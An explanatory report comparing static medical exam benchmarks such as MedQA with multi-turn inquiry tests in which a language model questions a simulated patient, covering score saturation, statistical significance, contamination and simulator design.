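# Why multi-turn inquiry tests separate medical language models that score nearly alike on exam questions

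## Exam questions and consultations as two kinds of test

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer medical questions for patients and clinicians. Developers usually compare them on questions from medical licensing exams, each of which describes a patient's case in a paragraph and asks for one answer. This is called static question answering because the model gets no new information after reading the case. A newer kind of test starts with little more than the patient's complaint. The model has to question a simulated patient, usually another language model working from a fixed case record, and decide when it knows enough to make a diagnosis.

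Models that score nearly alike when given all the information about a case can score very differently when they have to ask for it. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models both ways on 1,000 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Given the whole record, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite reached a correct or partly correct diagnosis in 75.1% and 74.7% of cases. When they had to obtain the record by asking questions and ordering tests, the figures fell to 50.3% and 38.5%, and the gap between the two models grew from 0.4 to 11.8 percentage points. How much of that increase comes from having to ask for information, and how much from the way researchers build such tests, depends on what each format requires of a model.

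### The MedQA format

MedQA is the exam benchmark that most papers quote. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, collected its questions from medical board exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan, using both real papers and mock tests that were free to read online. MedQA has 61,097 questions in three languages, including 12,723 in English from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). A "MedQA score" in an English-language paper generally means the result on the 1,273 English questions that Jin and colleagues set aside for testing.

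Some of the questions ask for a single fact, such as which symptom belongs to schizophrenia. Others present a vignette, a short written case that contains the findings needed to answer, and ask for the most likely diagnosis, the best treatment or the next examination. The English questions average about 117 words and punctuation marks, and the longest has 530. To stay within fair-use law, Jin and colleagues shuffled the answer options and deleted one wrong option at random from each US question, which left four. The score is accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly, so random guessing scores about 25%. A model gets no credit for its reasoning or for a sensible second choice. The best system of 2020 scored 36.7% on the English questions, and leading models now score above 90%.

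MedMCQA, another benchmark of this kind, has about 194,000 multiple-choice questions from Indian entrance exams and from mock tests by medical professionals. *Medmarks* (2026) includes it in a larger suite of medical tests.

### One case in two forms

One of Jin and colleagues' sample questions describes a 27-year-old man who comes to urgent care because it hurts to urinate. The test taker reads his history, physical examination and urine test results, then chooses the most likely cause from four options: *Chlamydia trachomatis* (a sexually transmitted bacterium), systemic lupus erythematosus (an autoimmune disease), *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* and *Treponema pallidum* (the bacterium that causes syphilis). The answer is chlamydia.

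Turning this exam question into a consultation means keeping the opening and hiding the rest. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) did this for all of MedQA. It gave the model only the patient's age, sex and chief complaint, and the model had to ask for everything else. For the man at urgent care, the model would be told only that a 27-year-old man has pain on urination. The left column below lists the hidden facts, and the right column gives an example of what the model would have to do to obtain each one.

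| Fact in the written case | What would bring it out |
|---|---|
| The pain began three days ago and is new to him | Asking about onset and earlier episodes |
| No visible blood in the urine, no pelvic pain | Asking about each |
| He and his girlfriend consistently use condoms | Asking about his sexual history |
| He had unprotected sex with someone else on a recent trip | Asking about travel, or about other partners |
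| No sores on the penis, no rash, no tenderness over the kidneys | Examining him |
| White blood cells in the urine, but a negative culture | Ordering urine microscopy and a culture |

The trip is the hard detail to uncover. If asked whether he has safe sex, the man could reply that he and his girlfriend always use condoms, and a model that then moved on would have a reason to drop the right diagnosis. In the exam version, the model doesn't have to think of asking about travel, because the sentence that reveals the trip begins "When asked about recent travel, he admits".

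Exam writers do much of this work before the model sees the case. A clinician could ask about or measure hundreds of things in a man with painful urination, and this vignette gives about two dozen. Some aren't useful, such as his mother's rheumatoid arthritis, which is presumably there to make the lupus option more plausible. The model still has to sort through these facts, but it doesn't have to decide what to ask or measure, which is harder. Ravenda and colleagues make the same criticism of medical benchmarks in general, saying that models receive cases clinicians have already worked up, with the history taken and the right tests ordered.

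About half of the man's findings are negative, and several of these help narrow the diagnosis. The absence of sores makes syphilis less likely, and the absence of tenderness over the kidneys makes it less likely that an infection has spread upwards. White blood cells in the urine with a negative culture suggest an organism that a routine culture does not grow, such as chlamydia. The vignette lists these findings for the reader, but in a consultation a doctor has to look for a finding to learn that it is absent. A doctor who has not thought of syphilis has little reason to look for sores.

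A model answering an exam question also doesn't have to decide when to stop gathering information. Question writers follow a rule that a knowledgeable candidate should be able to answer with the options covered, so the model can rely on the vignette to contain everything essential. A physician has no such assurance during a consultation. One who stops too early settles on a diagnosis before reaching the finding that would have overturned it, while continuing too long adds tests and delay for the patient.

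Chlamydia is the only one of the four options that commonly causes painful urination in a young man, so a model might well pick it from the opening line alone. This also affects the converted version, because Li and colleagues leave the question and its options in view throughout the consultation. They also tested models on the opening line without any questioning, and on the question with no patient information, which gives a baseline for judging the value of asking questions. Ravenda and colleagues offer no options, so the model has to name the disease unaided.

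### Four designs that share the name "multi-turn"

Researchers use the label "multi-turn" for at least four designs, only one of which requires the model to gather the facts by questioning a patient, as in *MediQ* and *Hx2Dx*. The cases can be adapted from exam questions. *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2026) takes 200 of its 1,000 cases from a set of USMLE-style questions rewritten as consultations, and the rest from sources that include dermatology cases, journal case reports and clinical records. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* adapts neurosurgical board questions in the same way. The information a model has at the end depends on its questions, so two models given the same patient may be reasoning from quite different evidence.

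A second design feeds the facts to the model in pieces. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) split 1,035 written cases, 600 of them from MedQA, into short segments and presented them one turn at a time. The model could answer at any turn or wait for more, but it could not ask questions. On the MedQA cases, GPT-5-mini scored 95.5% with the full vignette. When it saw the question at the start, its first answer was right only 76.5% of the time, although it was instructed to wait until it had enough information. When the question was held back until the last turn, accuracy returned to 95.0%. Most of this model's drop in accuracy therefore came from answering early, rather than from receiving the facts over several turns. The design helps show whether a model stops too soon, but it cannot show whether the model would have asked about the trip, because the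 segments add up to the complete vignette whatever the model does.

In other tests, the user asks the questions and the model answers. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) takes 2,437 conversations from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where physicians reply to the public, and has models answer the patients' real follow-up questions. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (Manczak, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a more adversarial test, MedQA-Followup. The model first answers a MedQA question as usual, then receives a message that asks it to check its work, reports that somebody favours a wrong option, or supplies a plausible passage that supports one.

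Models with similar exam scores can also diverge over several turns when they don't have to discover anything about the patient. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 began with nearly equal scores of 91.2% and 92.5%. After a message invoking a senior clinician's belief in a wrong answer, Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 54.0% while GPT-4.1 stayed at 92.0%. When the misleading passage looked like something retrieved from a knowledge base, they fell to 13.5% and 47.8% respectively. Both models had the full vignette from the first message, so the gap between them reflects how well they held to correct answers under pressure and is not evidence of how well they take a history.

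HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses the remaining design. The model receives an existing conversation up to the user's latest message and writes only the next reply. *MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 grading criteria, which 262 physicians helped validate. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), and the negative points penalise harmful content. HealthBench Professional, a later version for clinicians' queries, has 525 cases that also each call for the next response in a conversation (*InclusionMed*, 2026).

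Papers disagree on whether HealthBench counts as an interactive test. Gong and colleagues list it as supporting multiple turns, alongside *MediQ*, and so does *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026). Ravenda and colleagues class it as static. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) also separates simulated conversations from the review of replies at one turn. For measuring inquiry, "static" seems the right classification. A HealthBench criterion can reward a reply for asking about something the user left out, but the test ends before anyone answers, so the model never has to use the missing information. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) similarly treats HealthBench as a structured way of judging answers, not a full test of clinical reasoning.

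This report covers the first design, in which the model questions the patient. "Multi-turn inquiry test" refers only to that design, and "doctor model" refers to the language model that plays the physician.

### How medicine examines its own students

Medical schools faced this problem long before language model developers did, and they test students both ways. *MedQA-CS* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains the division with Miller's pyramid, a scheme from 1990 that ranks competence by what a student can demonstrate. Written exams test the two lower levels, "knows" and "knows how". The next level, "shows how", requires a performance, so schools test it with the Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE). Students go through a series of stations, and at many of them a trained actor plays a patient from a script while an examiner marks the encounter against a checklist.

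The United States had a national exam of this kind, USMLE Step 2 Clinical Skills (Step 2 CS). Each student saw 12 cases. For each one, the student read a sheet at the door with the patient's name, age, complaint and vital signs, then went in to take the history, examine the patient and explain the likely causes. The student then wrote a note listing possible diagnoses. In the sample case that Yao and colleagues reproduce, a 46-year-old man with chest pain, the history alone takes 30 to 40 questions.

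The sponsors of Step 2 CS suspended the exam in May 2020 because of the pandemic, and USMLE (2021) announced the following January that they had given up their plan to relaunch it. The sponsors did not argue that written papers had made it unnecessary. Other parts of the licensing sequence would still test some of the same skills, for instance through computer-based case simulations, but USMLE described these as "not a replacement for Step 2 CS". Medical schools still run their own OSCEs. In AAFP's *Sponsors End USMLE Step 2 Clinical Skills Exam*, Karen Mitchell of the American Academy of Family Physicians said that dropping the national exam removed a redundancy with these OSCEs, though she added that their quality varied from school to school.

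Inquiry tests for language models are structured like an OSCE. A simulated patient replaces the actor and answers the doctor model's questions from the case record. Rubric items replace the entries on the examiner's list. Each item is one piece of information that a competent clinician should ask about in that case, such as whether the man with painful urination has had other partners. Coverage is the share of these items, or of the facts in the record, that the doctor model has obtained. A judge model, which is also a language model, replaces the examiner and decides whether the doctor model has met a rubric item or reached the correct diagnosis. *MedDialogRubrics* has all of these parts, with 5,200 invented patients and more than 60,000 rubric items, or roughly a dozen for each patient.

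Other tests use some of the same terms differently. HealthBench also has rubrics, but its criteria describe qualities of a reply. Zheng and colleagues use "coverage" for how many of 30 criteria a single written answer satisfies, with no patient to question. In an inquiry test, coverage measures what the doctor model found out, and the diagnosis is marked separately. A model could correctly guess that the man at urgent care has chlamydia, because it is common, without asking about his trip or his other partners.

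## Why MedQA scores bunch together at the top

Vals AI, an independent platform that tests language models, no longer runs MedQA on new releases because almost all recent models score above 95%. Its final table, Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), dates from 16 April and ranks 95 models. The top eleven score between 95.81% and 96.52%. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, ranks first, ahead of the company's newer GPT 5, GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.4. GPT 5 Mini scores less than half a point below o1, at a sixtieth of the input price. It would be surprising if o1 were the best of these models at medicine, and these scores are little evidence that it is.

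### How large a gap the test can detect

A MedQA score is an estimate from a sample of questions. Another 2,000 questions of the same kind would give the same model a slightly different score, and the standard error measures how much the score would typically vary from sample to sample. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* questions, the formula is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model that answers 96% of 2,000 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.96 × 0.04 / 2,000) = 0.0044, or 0.44 percentage points. If two such models each answer a separate set of questions, the standard error of the difference between them is √2 times as large, or 0.62 points. By the usual convention, a difference counts as more than chance only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.2 points here. The eleven leading models span 0.71 points, or roughly 14 questions in 2,000. Eleven equally good models,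 each tested on its own 2,000 questions, would span about 1.3 points on average by chance.

The leaderboard score includes both original and altered exam questions. Vals AI drew 2,000 questions at random from MedQA and used GPT-4o to produce five altered versions of each, adding stereotypes about Black, Hispanic, White, Asian or Indigenous patients while keeping the correct answer the same. In an early edition of Vals AI's *MedQA Benchmark*, o1 Preview scores 95.0% on the original questions but 93.0% overall. In a later edition, o1 scores 96.9% on the original questions and 96.5% overall. Two models that do equally well on the original questions could therefore differ by a point on the leaderboard because they react differently to a sentence that calls the patient hostile or distrustful.

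Pooling the versions also shrinks the error bars. When a benchmark has several parts, Vals AI combines their standard errors with a formula that, for six equally weighted parts of similar accuracy, amounts to dividing the error of one part by √6. GPT 5 scored 96.32%, which gives a standard error of 0.42 points for a single set of 2,000 questions and 0.17 after the division. This matches the ±0.17 shown on Vals AI's *GPT 5* page. But the formula assumes that the six parts are independent, and here they are versions of the same 2,000 questions. A model that doesn't know the treatment for a disease will probably miss all six versions of the question, so the last five misses add little information.

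The real error is therefore between 0.17 and 0.42 points, and probably nearer the top of that range. With an error of 0.17, any gap above about half a point would count as real, and o1 would beat Gemini 3 Flash in eleventh place, but with an error of 0.42 o1 would not. Vals AI's *o1* page gives ±0.33 for almost the same score as GPT 5's, so Vals AI apparently calculated the two error bars differently.

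Scores from different testers are even harder to compare. Vals AI reports a MedQA score of 94.1% for GPT-5.2, while *ClinFusion* (2026), a paper on a medical model that also tests commercial ones, reports 91.0%. That three-point gap is several times the spread among the top eleven models. The gap is widest for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which scored 43.3% on the Vals leaderboard and 89.9% in *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026). A gap that large presumably comes from how one of the testers ran the model or read its answers, rather than from the model's medical knowledge.

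### Comparing two models on the same questions

The margin of 1.2 points is calculated as if each model answered a separate set of questions. On a benchmark, all models answer the same questions, so they can be compared with McNemar's test, which is more sensitive. The test counts only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, since the rest cannot favour either model. If the models were equally good, either one would be equally likely to get such a question right.

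Suppose two models answer the same 2,000 questions with these results:

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 1,907 | 20 |
| Model A wrong | 13 | 60 |

Model A scores 96.35% and model B 96.0%. On 33 questions only one of them is correct, A on 20 and B on 13. A fair coin tossed 33 times gives a split at least this uneven about 30% of the time, so the result does not show that either model is better. The split would have to be at least 23 to 10 for that probability to fall below the conventional 5%.

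In this example, pairing cuts the margin of error for the difference from 1.2 points to about 0.6, because most of the luck in drawing easy or hard questions affects both models alike. The 0.71-point gap between the first and eleventh models on the Vals leaderboard might therefore be statistically significant in a paired test, depending on how many questions only one of them gets right. Readers can't check, because the leaderboard lists only totals. Even a significant result would need some caution, since comparing the highest and lowest of eleven scores makes a false positive more likely.

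Nananukul and Kejriwal tested whether several models voting together do better than one. A majority vote among twelve models scored 88.0% across four benchmarks, while the best single model scored 88.3%. By McNemar's test, two equally accurate systems would differ by at least this much with probability 0.47, so the results don't show that either is more accurate.

### Questions that cannot separate strong models

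A question helps rank models only if some get it right and others get it wrong. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, all twelve models correctly answered 668 of the 1,273 MedQA test questions, including Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 that scored 67.5% overall. Every model missed another 12 questions. More than half of the exam therefore does not help rank the models, and most of the remaining questions mainly separate weak models from strong ones. The two best models, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, each missed only 68 questions and scored 94.7%. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 94.4% and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 94.0%, and the 95% confidence intervals of all four models overlapped. Nananukul and Kejriwal concluded that the scores could sort models into tiers but could not rank those in the top tier.

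Some of the questions that models still miss are faulty. The most thorough check is in *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (Saab, Tu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Med-Gemini, Google's family of medical models. At least three US physicians answered each MedQA test question, assessed the official answer and noted any missing information. The physicians unanimously judged that 3.8% of the questions lacked essential information, such as a figure or lab result, 2.9% probably had a wrong official answer and 0.7% allowed more than one correct answer. Together, these faults affect 7.4% of the test, or about 94 questions. A physician who later reviewed samples for *Medmarks* also found MedQA questions that depend on an electrocardiogram the dataset does not include.

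Faulty questions don't set a simple 92.6% ceiling on honest scores, because models often give the official answer to them. When Saab and colleagues removed these questions, Med-Gemini's accuracy rose only from 91.1% to 91.8%. These figures imply that it gave the official answer to roughly 82% of the questions physicians considered unfit and 92% of the others. The best models of 2026 must also give the official answer to some faulty questions, since they make only 68 errors and the test has 94 such questions. In some cases, a figure missing from the question may not have been necessary. In others, the model may have remembered the answer or picked up a hint from the options, and a correct answer is then weak evidence of medical ability.

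The number of questions counted as faulty also depends on how many physicians must agree. When Saab and colleagues required only a majority instead of a unanimous vote, they discarded up to 20.9% of the test, and Med-Gemini's accuracy rose to 92.9%.

Faulty questions can lower every model's score without changing the order. Nananukul and Kejriwal found 107 questions across their four benchmarks that all twelve models missed, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same answer. They then used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, to audit the answer keys. The audit flagged 65 of the 107 keys as wrong, outdated or ambiguous. It also flagged 60 of the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed. Faults in these questions matter more because they can decide a close comparison. Removing all 125 flagged questions left the order of the twelve models unchanged. The faults may therefore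 understate the gaps between the best models, but they do not seem to have produced a false ranking.

### Familiar questions and helpful options

MedQA has been public since 2020, and Vals AI warns that models may have seen it in training. Vals AI's own sample makes this more likely. It has 2,000 questions, but the official test set has only 1,273, so at least 727 must come from the parts of MedQA that developers are free to train on. Saab and colleagues trained Med-Gemini on MedQA's training questions, as Google had done with its predecessor, Med-PaLM 2. If several companies train on the same public questions, their models will tend to improve on the same items, which pushes all the scores towards the top.

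Developers rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders have to look for signs of memorization in a model's output. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the answer options and asked it to reconstruct the hidden question. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, decided whether the result matched the original. On MedQA and two similar sets, MedMCQA and the newer MedBullets, the models reconstructed between 9.3% and 26.8% of the questions. On average, models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of the others.

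Memory could explain the 7.4-point gap, but so could some questions being easier both to answer and to reconstruct from their options. For example, four options that name sexually transmitted infections already reveal a good deal about the question. A model may also have seen a question and still fail to reproduce it. The experiment does show fairly clearly that recognisable memory cannot account for most of the score. Every model answered between 56% and 71% of all questions correctly without being able to reconstruct them, and these questions were the largest group for each model.

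The answer options seem to matter more. Nananukul and Kejriwal asked the same questions again without the options, and the judge compared each free-text answer with the official one. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Every model lost at least about 24 points, and the two versions of MedGemma, Google's open models for medicine, lost the most, at 40.0 and 37.6 points. The options also brought the models' scores closer together. On average, a company's larger model led its smaller one by 10.1 points with the options and 13.4 without them, and the gap widened for all six companies.

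Part of the 31-point drop comes from exam questions that have no single answer without their options, rather than from the loss of hints. Vals AI's sample question describes a 27-year-old woman whose symptoms fit cystic fibrosis and asks which statement about a complication of vitamin deficiency is most likely true. The correct option concerns slow blood clotting caused by a lack of vitamin K. A model without the options could reasonably mention night blindness from a lack of vitamin A, and the judge would probably mark it wrong. The widening gap between large and small models is better evidence than the size of the drop, because all the models faced the same badly posed questions.

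One stress test in *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) examined how models use options that they can't properly judge. It used 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that come with an image, and withheld the image. When the testers replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", accuracy rose by about 5 to 8 points. A model that detected that the image was missing might have chosen "Unknown" and lost accuracy, but the models apparently ruled it out and chose among the rest. With one correct and four wrong options, ruling out a wrong one raises a pure guesser's chances from 20% to 25%, which is most of the gain.

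The same test replaced more of the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. As expected, this made the questions easier when the models could see the image. Without the image, accuracy fell towards chance as more options were replaced. The models had apparently relied on which options usually appear with a given kind of question. The size of the effect does not carry over to MedQA, because these were image questions with the image removed, while the text of a MedQA question usually contains what is needed to answer it.

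Test writers can also give away the answer through the wording. *MedQA-MM* (2026), another project on questions with images, screens for options that stand out by their length, position or grammar, use absolute wording, or repeat words from the question. It edits these options and compares the original and edited versions, with 306 pairs for differences in length alone. These cues help any model that has learned to notice them, whatever it knows about the disease.

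### Two explanations for a near-tie

Two models can score almost the same on MedQA for one or both of two reasons. They may differ in the ability that exam questions measure, but too few questions remain that can reveal the difference. Or they may be about equally good at answering written cases and differ in a skill the exam does not test, such as questioning a patient. Adding more questions, or harder ones of the same kind, would solve only the first problem.

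Harder exams make it possible to test the first explanation. Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *MedXpertQA*, collected 37,543 questions from sources that included US licensing exams, the board exams of 17 American specialties and textbooks. They discarded the easy ones in two ways. A question went out if any of a group of basic language models answered it correctly four times out of four. Zuo and colleagues also used the answers of human test takers to calculate a Brier score for most questions:

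B = (1/N) × Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

Here *N* is the number of options, yᵢ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, and ŷᵢ is the share of people who chose option *i*. The score is 0 if everyone picks the correct answer, and it rises as people concentrate on wrong ones. Two questions with 40% correct answers are equally hard by accuracy alone, but the Brier score is higher for the one where the other 60% all chose the same wrong option.

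Zuo and colleagues then had language models write extra wrong options and rephrase the surviving questions to make memorised wording less useful. Licensed physicians reviewed and corrected the results. The text-only part has 2,450 test questions with ten options each, so guessing scores about 10%. GPT-4o scored 30.4% and o1 scored 44.7%, although o1 was tested on only a tenth of the questions because of the cost. Medical students and trainees preparing for their licensing exams averaged 42.6%.

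*ClinFusion* reports scores for three more recent models on both exams:

| Model | MedQA | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.1% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.0% | 40.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4% | 36.9% |

The range between first and last grows from 4.7 points on MedQA to 28.4 on MedXpertQA. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are 0.6 points apart on MedQA, where two independent scores would have to differ by about 2.3 points to be distinguishable from chance. On MedXpertQA they are 3.5 points apart and would need about 2.7. The standard error of each score is larger on the harder exam, because a proportion near 40% varies more than one near 90%, but the gap between the models grows by much more. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports that GPT-5 led GPT-4o by 4.8 points on MedQA, with 95.8%, and by about 26 on the reasoning questions of MedXpertQA.

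Part of that last gap may come from how Zuo and colleagues built the exam. They removed questions that a set of older models could reliably answer, which lowers the scores of those models and closely related ones, and GPT-4o itself helped write the new wrong options. This affects the comparison among the three models in the table less, since all of them came out after the exam. Scores on MedXpertQA are also still well below 100%. In *Sage-Med* (November 2026), GPT-6.2-Sol scored 61.3% on the text questions and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 45.4%.

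Harder questions don't necessarily separate the top models. MedBullets was harder than MedQA for every model that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested, but their version has only 303 questions, and the four leading models overlapped there too. Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026), in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, dropped the multiple-choice format. Clinicians wrote five difficult cases and marked the models' written answers against 184 criteria, weighted by importance. Claude Opus 4.7 earned 47% of the available marks, GPT 5.4 38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%. The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only cases on which the three models averaged below 60%. Five cases are also too few to rank the models.

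None of these harder exams tests inquiry. Ten options instead of four would make it harder to choose a diagnosis for the man with painful urination, but the model would still be told about his recent trip without having to ask.

Saturation explains many of the ties on MedQA, and a harder exam separates some of the tied models. But it doesn't explain well why the two models that Ravenda and colleagues tested scored about the same on the full record, since both scored only about 75%. With 1,000 cases, chance could hide a difference of about 4 points between them, but not the 11.8-point gap on the interactive test.

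## How a simulated consultation is run

In the interactive half of *Hx2Dx*, where that 11.8-point gap appeared, the doctor model starts with one sentence about a patient and has up to 50 turns to reach a diagnosis. Ravenda and colleagues prepare each case once, before testing begins, so every model meets the same patient. They take a published case report and divide it into four parts:

c = (x₀, S, R, D)

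Here x₀ is a one-sentence referral with the patient's age, sex and complaint. S is a script of what the patient could plausibly report, such as symptoms and when they began, past illnesses, medicines and family history. R is a registry of the examinations and tests that the treating doctors documented, with the results, and D is their diagnosis. The doctor model is given only x₀. A single language model, with different instructions for each role, runs the other three agents. One plays the patient from S, one returns results from R, and one compares the doctor model's final answer with D. The patient agent has no access to the test results or the diagnosis, so it can't reveal them. Ravenda and colleagues leave out patients who could not speak when they arrived, such as those in a coma, because their history would have to come from relatives.

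### The loop

At each turn t, the doctor model, written π, chooses an action aₜ on the basis of the history so far:

aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ₋₁)

hₜ = (x₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ)

The symbol oₜ stands for the reply to action aₜ, so the history is the referral followed by every action and reply in order. The model can take three kinds of action:

- ASK(q) puts a question q to the patient, who answers from the script.
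- TEST(r) requests an examination or investigation r. If the registry contains it, the model gets the documented result, including any image from the original report. If not, the model learns only that the test is unavailable.
- FINAL DIAGNOSIS(d) names a disease d and ends the consultation.

*Hx2Dx* uses journal cases, but the man with painful urination illustrates the loop. Suppose two models both begin by asking about safe sex and get his misleading reply about condoms, which becomes part of the history. One might then move on to kidney stones. The other might order urine microscopy, see white blood cells and go back to ask about other partners. After three turns, the models have different evidence about the same man, and each chooses its fourth action from its own history.

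A model could also sensibly order a genetic test for chlamydia, but the written case has no such result, so the model would use a turn and get no new information. But because the results agent only looks up findings, every test result the doctor model sees is one that the treating doctors recorded.

The model decides when to stop, but if it reaches 50 turns without a diagnosis, it has to give one on the evidence it has. Ravenda and colleagues set the limit so that a model could not succeed by ordering every test it could think of. Two of their seven models used nearly all 50 turns, while two others usually stopped after 20 to 25. *MedDialogRubrics* allows only 12 turns, and *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* allows 16 on its EviMed cases. The turn limit affects what a benchmark measures, because a model with 12 turns has to ask its most useful questions first.

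### Three early tests

*An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) presented CRAFT-MD, one of three projects that established this format. The paper was submitted for publication in August 2023. One language model played the patient in everyday language, another compared the tested model's final diagnosis with the correct one, and physicians reviewed a sample of the conversations. Harvard Medical School reported that this set-up could process 10,000 conversations in two to three days, plus 15 to 16 hours of expert review. Without the two models, people would need an estimated 500 hours to play the patients and 650 hours to mark the diagnoses.

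CRAFT-MD used 2,000 vignettes, 1,800 of them from MedQA. GPT-4 picked the right diagnosis from four options in 82.0% of cases when it read the vignette and 62.7% when it had to question the patient. Without the options, the figures were 48.6% and 26.4%. When GPT-4 had the options but was given only the patient's opening description, it scored 52.0%, so questioning the patient added about 11 points but left accuracy about 19 points below the vignette score. Accuracy rose to 66.9% when Johri and colleagues had the conversation rewritten as a single paragraph, so some of that shortfall came from the conversational format rather than from missing facts. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* later applied CRAFT-MD to neurosurgical board questions and also found lower accuracy in conversation.

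*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024) added a separate agent to provide examination and test results. Each doctor model had 20 exchanges per case, on cases adapted from MedQA, and ordinary MedQA scores only weakly predicted the results. GPT-4 diagnosed 52% of cases correctly with 20 exchanges, 25% with 10, and slightly under 52% with 30. Which model plays the patient may also matter. GPT-4 scored 52% when GPT-4 also played the patient, 48% with GPT-3.5 and 46% with Mixtral, but with a little over 200 cases, these differences could be due to chance. *Medmarks* still includes AgentClinic, with a default of 20 turns.

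*MediQ*, also from 2024, focused on when a model stops asking questions and answers. At each turn, Li and colleagues told the model either to ask a question or to answer, and in most cases the models asked nothing. When they had the option to ask, their accuracy was on average 11.3% lower, in relative terms, than when they had to answer immediately from the same opening line. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the MedQA cases, for example, fell from 45.6% to 42.2%. Many of its questions were repeats or had no answer in the record. When Li and colleagues removed the repeats and turned the conversation into a paragraph, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to about 48%.

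A better rule for stopping helped more. GPT-3.5 had to rate its confidence on a five-point scale, explain the rating and keep asking questions until the rating was high enough. Its accuracy then reached 50.2%, compared with 55.8% when it had the full record. The models in *Hx2Dx* ask questions much more readily, so which questions they ask probably matters more than whether they ask.

### Keeping the patient to the record

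If a simulated patient invents a symptom, the doctor model may reason correctly and still get the case wrong. Li and colleagues compared three ways of having GPT-3.5 play the patient. When it received only the patient's record and the doctor's question, the record supported 55.9% of the statements in its replies. Telling it to answer truthfully and only from the record raised this to 62.8%. The version they adopted raised it to 89.1%. In that version, the record consists of atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and the patient model answers by selecting the relevant ones.

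*MedDialogRubrics* also breaks the record into atomic facts, then adds a correction loop. If a reply conflicts with the facts, the system blocks it and sends the patient model a warning, for example that the record describes a non-smoker. The patient model then has to answer again. The warning stays in place for the rest of the consultation so that the patient doesn't repeat the mistake. An ablation, an experiment that compares versions of a system with and without particular parts, measured how much each part helped:

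| Patient design | Hallucination rate | Relevance of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0.129 | 0.920 |
| With atomic facts | 0.076 | 0.951 |
| With atomic facts and the correction loop | 0.049 | 0.992 |

The atomic facts account for about two thirds of the fall in hallucinations. *MedDialogRubrics* overstates the result by calling it "hallucination-free". If the final rate applies to each reply and errors are independent, about 45% of 12-turn consultations would still contain at least one invented detail. With instructions alone, the figure would be about 81%.

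EviMed, the set of cases in *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*, also limits the patient to drawing on at most two facts per reply. A separate reporter returns examination and laboratory findings verbatim. Splitting the cases into facts seems to have lost little information. Across the five sources of cases, a model's accuracy with the list of facts differed by at most 2.5 points from its accuracy with the original description.

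Because of the two-fact limit, even an ideal interviewer might not uncover everything in 16 turns. The cases from hospital records have on average about 22 facts that only the patient can supply, which would take at least 11 questions, and another 21 from examinations and tests.

The simulated patient in *Hx2Dx* follows a script, answers briefly in everyday language and gives only what the question asks for, with no set number of facts. A different agent provides test results, so the patient can't reveal them by accident.

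Simulators also differ in how they handle questions the record doesn't answer. The EviMed patient says it is unsure, while the patient in *MedDialogRubrics* gives a plausible reply that doesn't contradict the record. A real patient would usually know whether he had vomited that morning, so "I'm not sure" sounds odd and suggests that the case contains nothing on the subject. An invented "no" sounds more natural, but it may not fit the disease, and two doctor models that ask the same question could get different answers.

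### Why a talkative patient spoils the test

A simulated patient can stick to the record and still spoil the test by saying too much. Suppose the doctor model opens by asking what has been going on, and the patient recites the whole script. After one turn, the history h₁ contains all of S. The man with painful urination would have described his trip before the model could ask about travel. Only the examinations and tests would be left to find, and in a benchmark without them, the model would be reading a vignette.

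Ravenda and colleagues keep their simulated patient's answers brief because a talkative patient would give a model that asks one vague question as much information as a model that asks ten good ones. The scores would then largely hide differences in how well models take a history. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* comes close to using such a patient. Its patient begins by presenting a detailed case, including medical history and diagnostic findings, and the conversation lasts three rounds. That may be adequate for studying how a patient's biases sway a model, but it leaves the model little to find out by asking questions.

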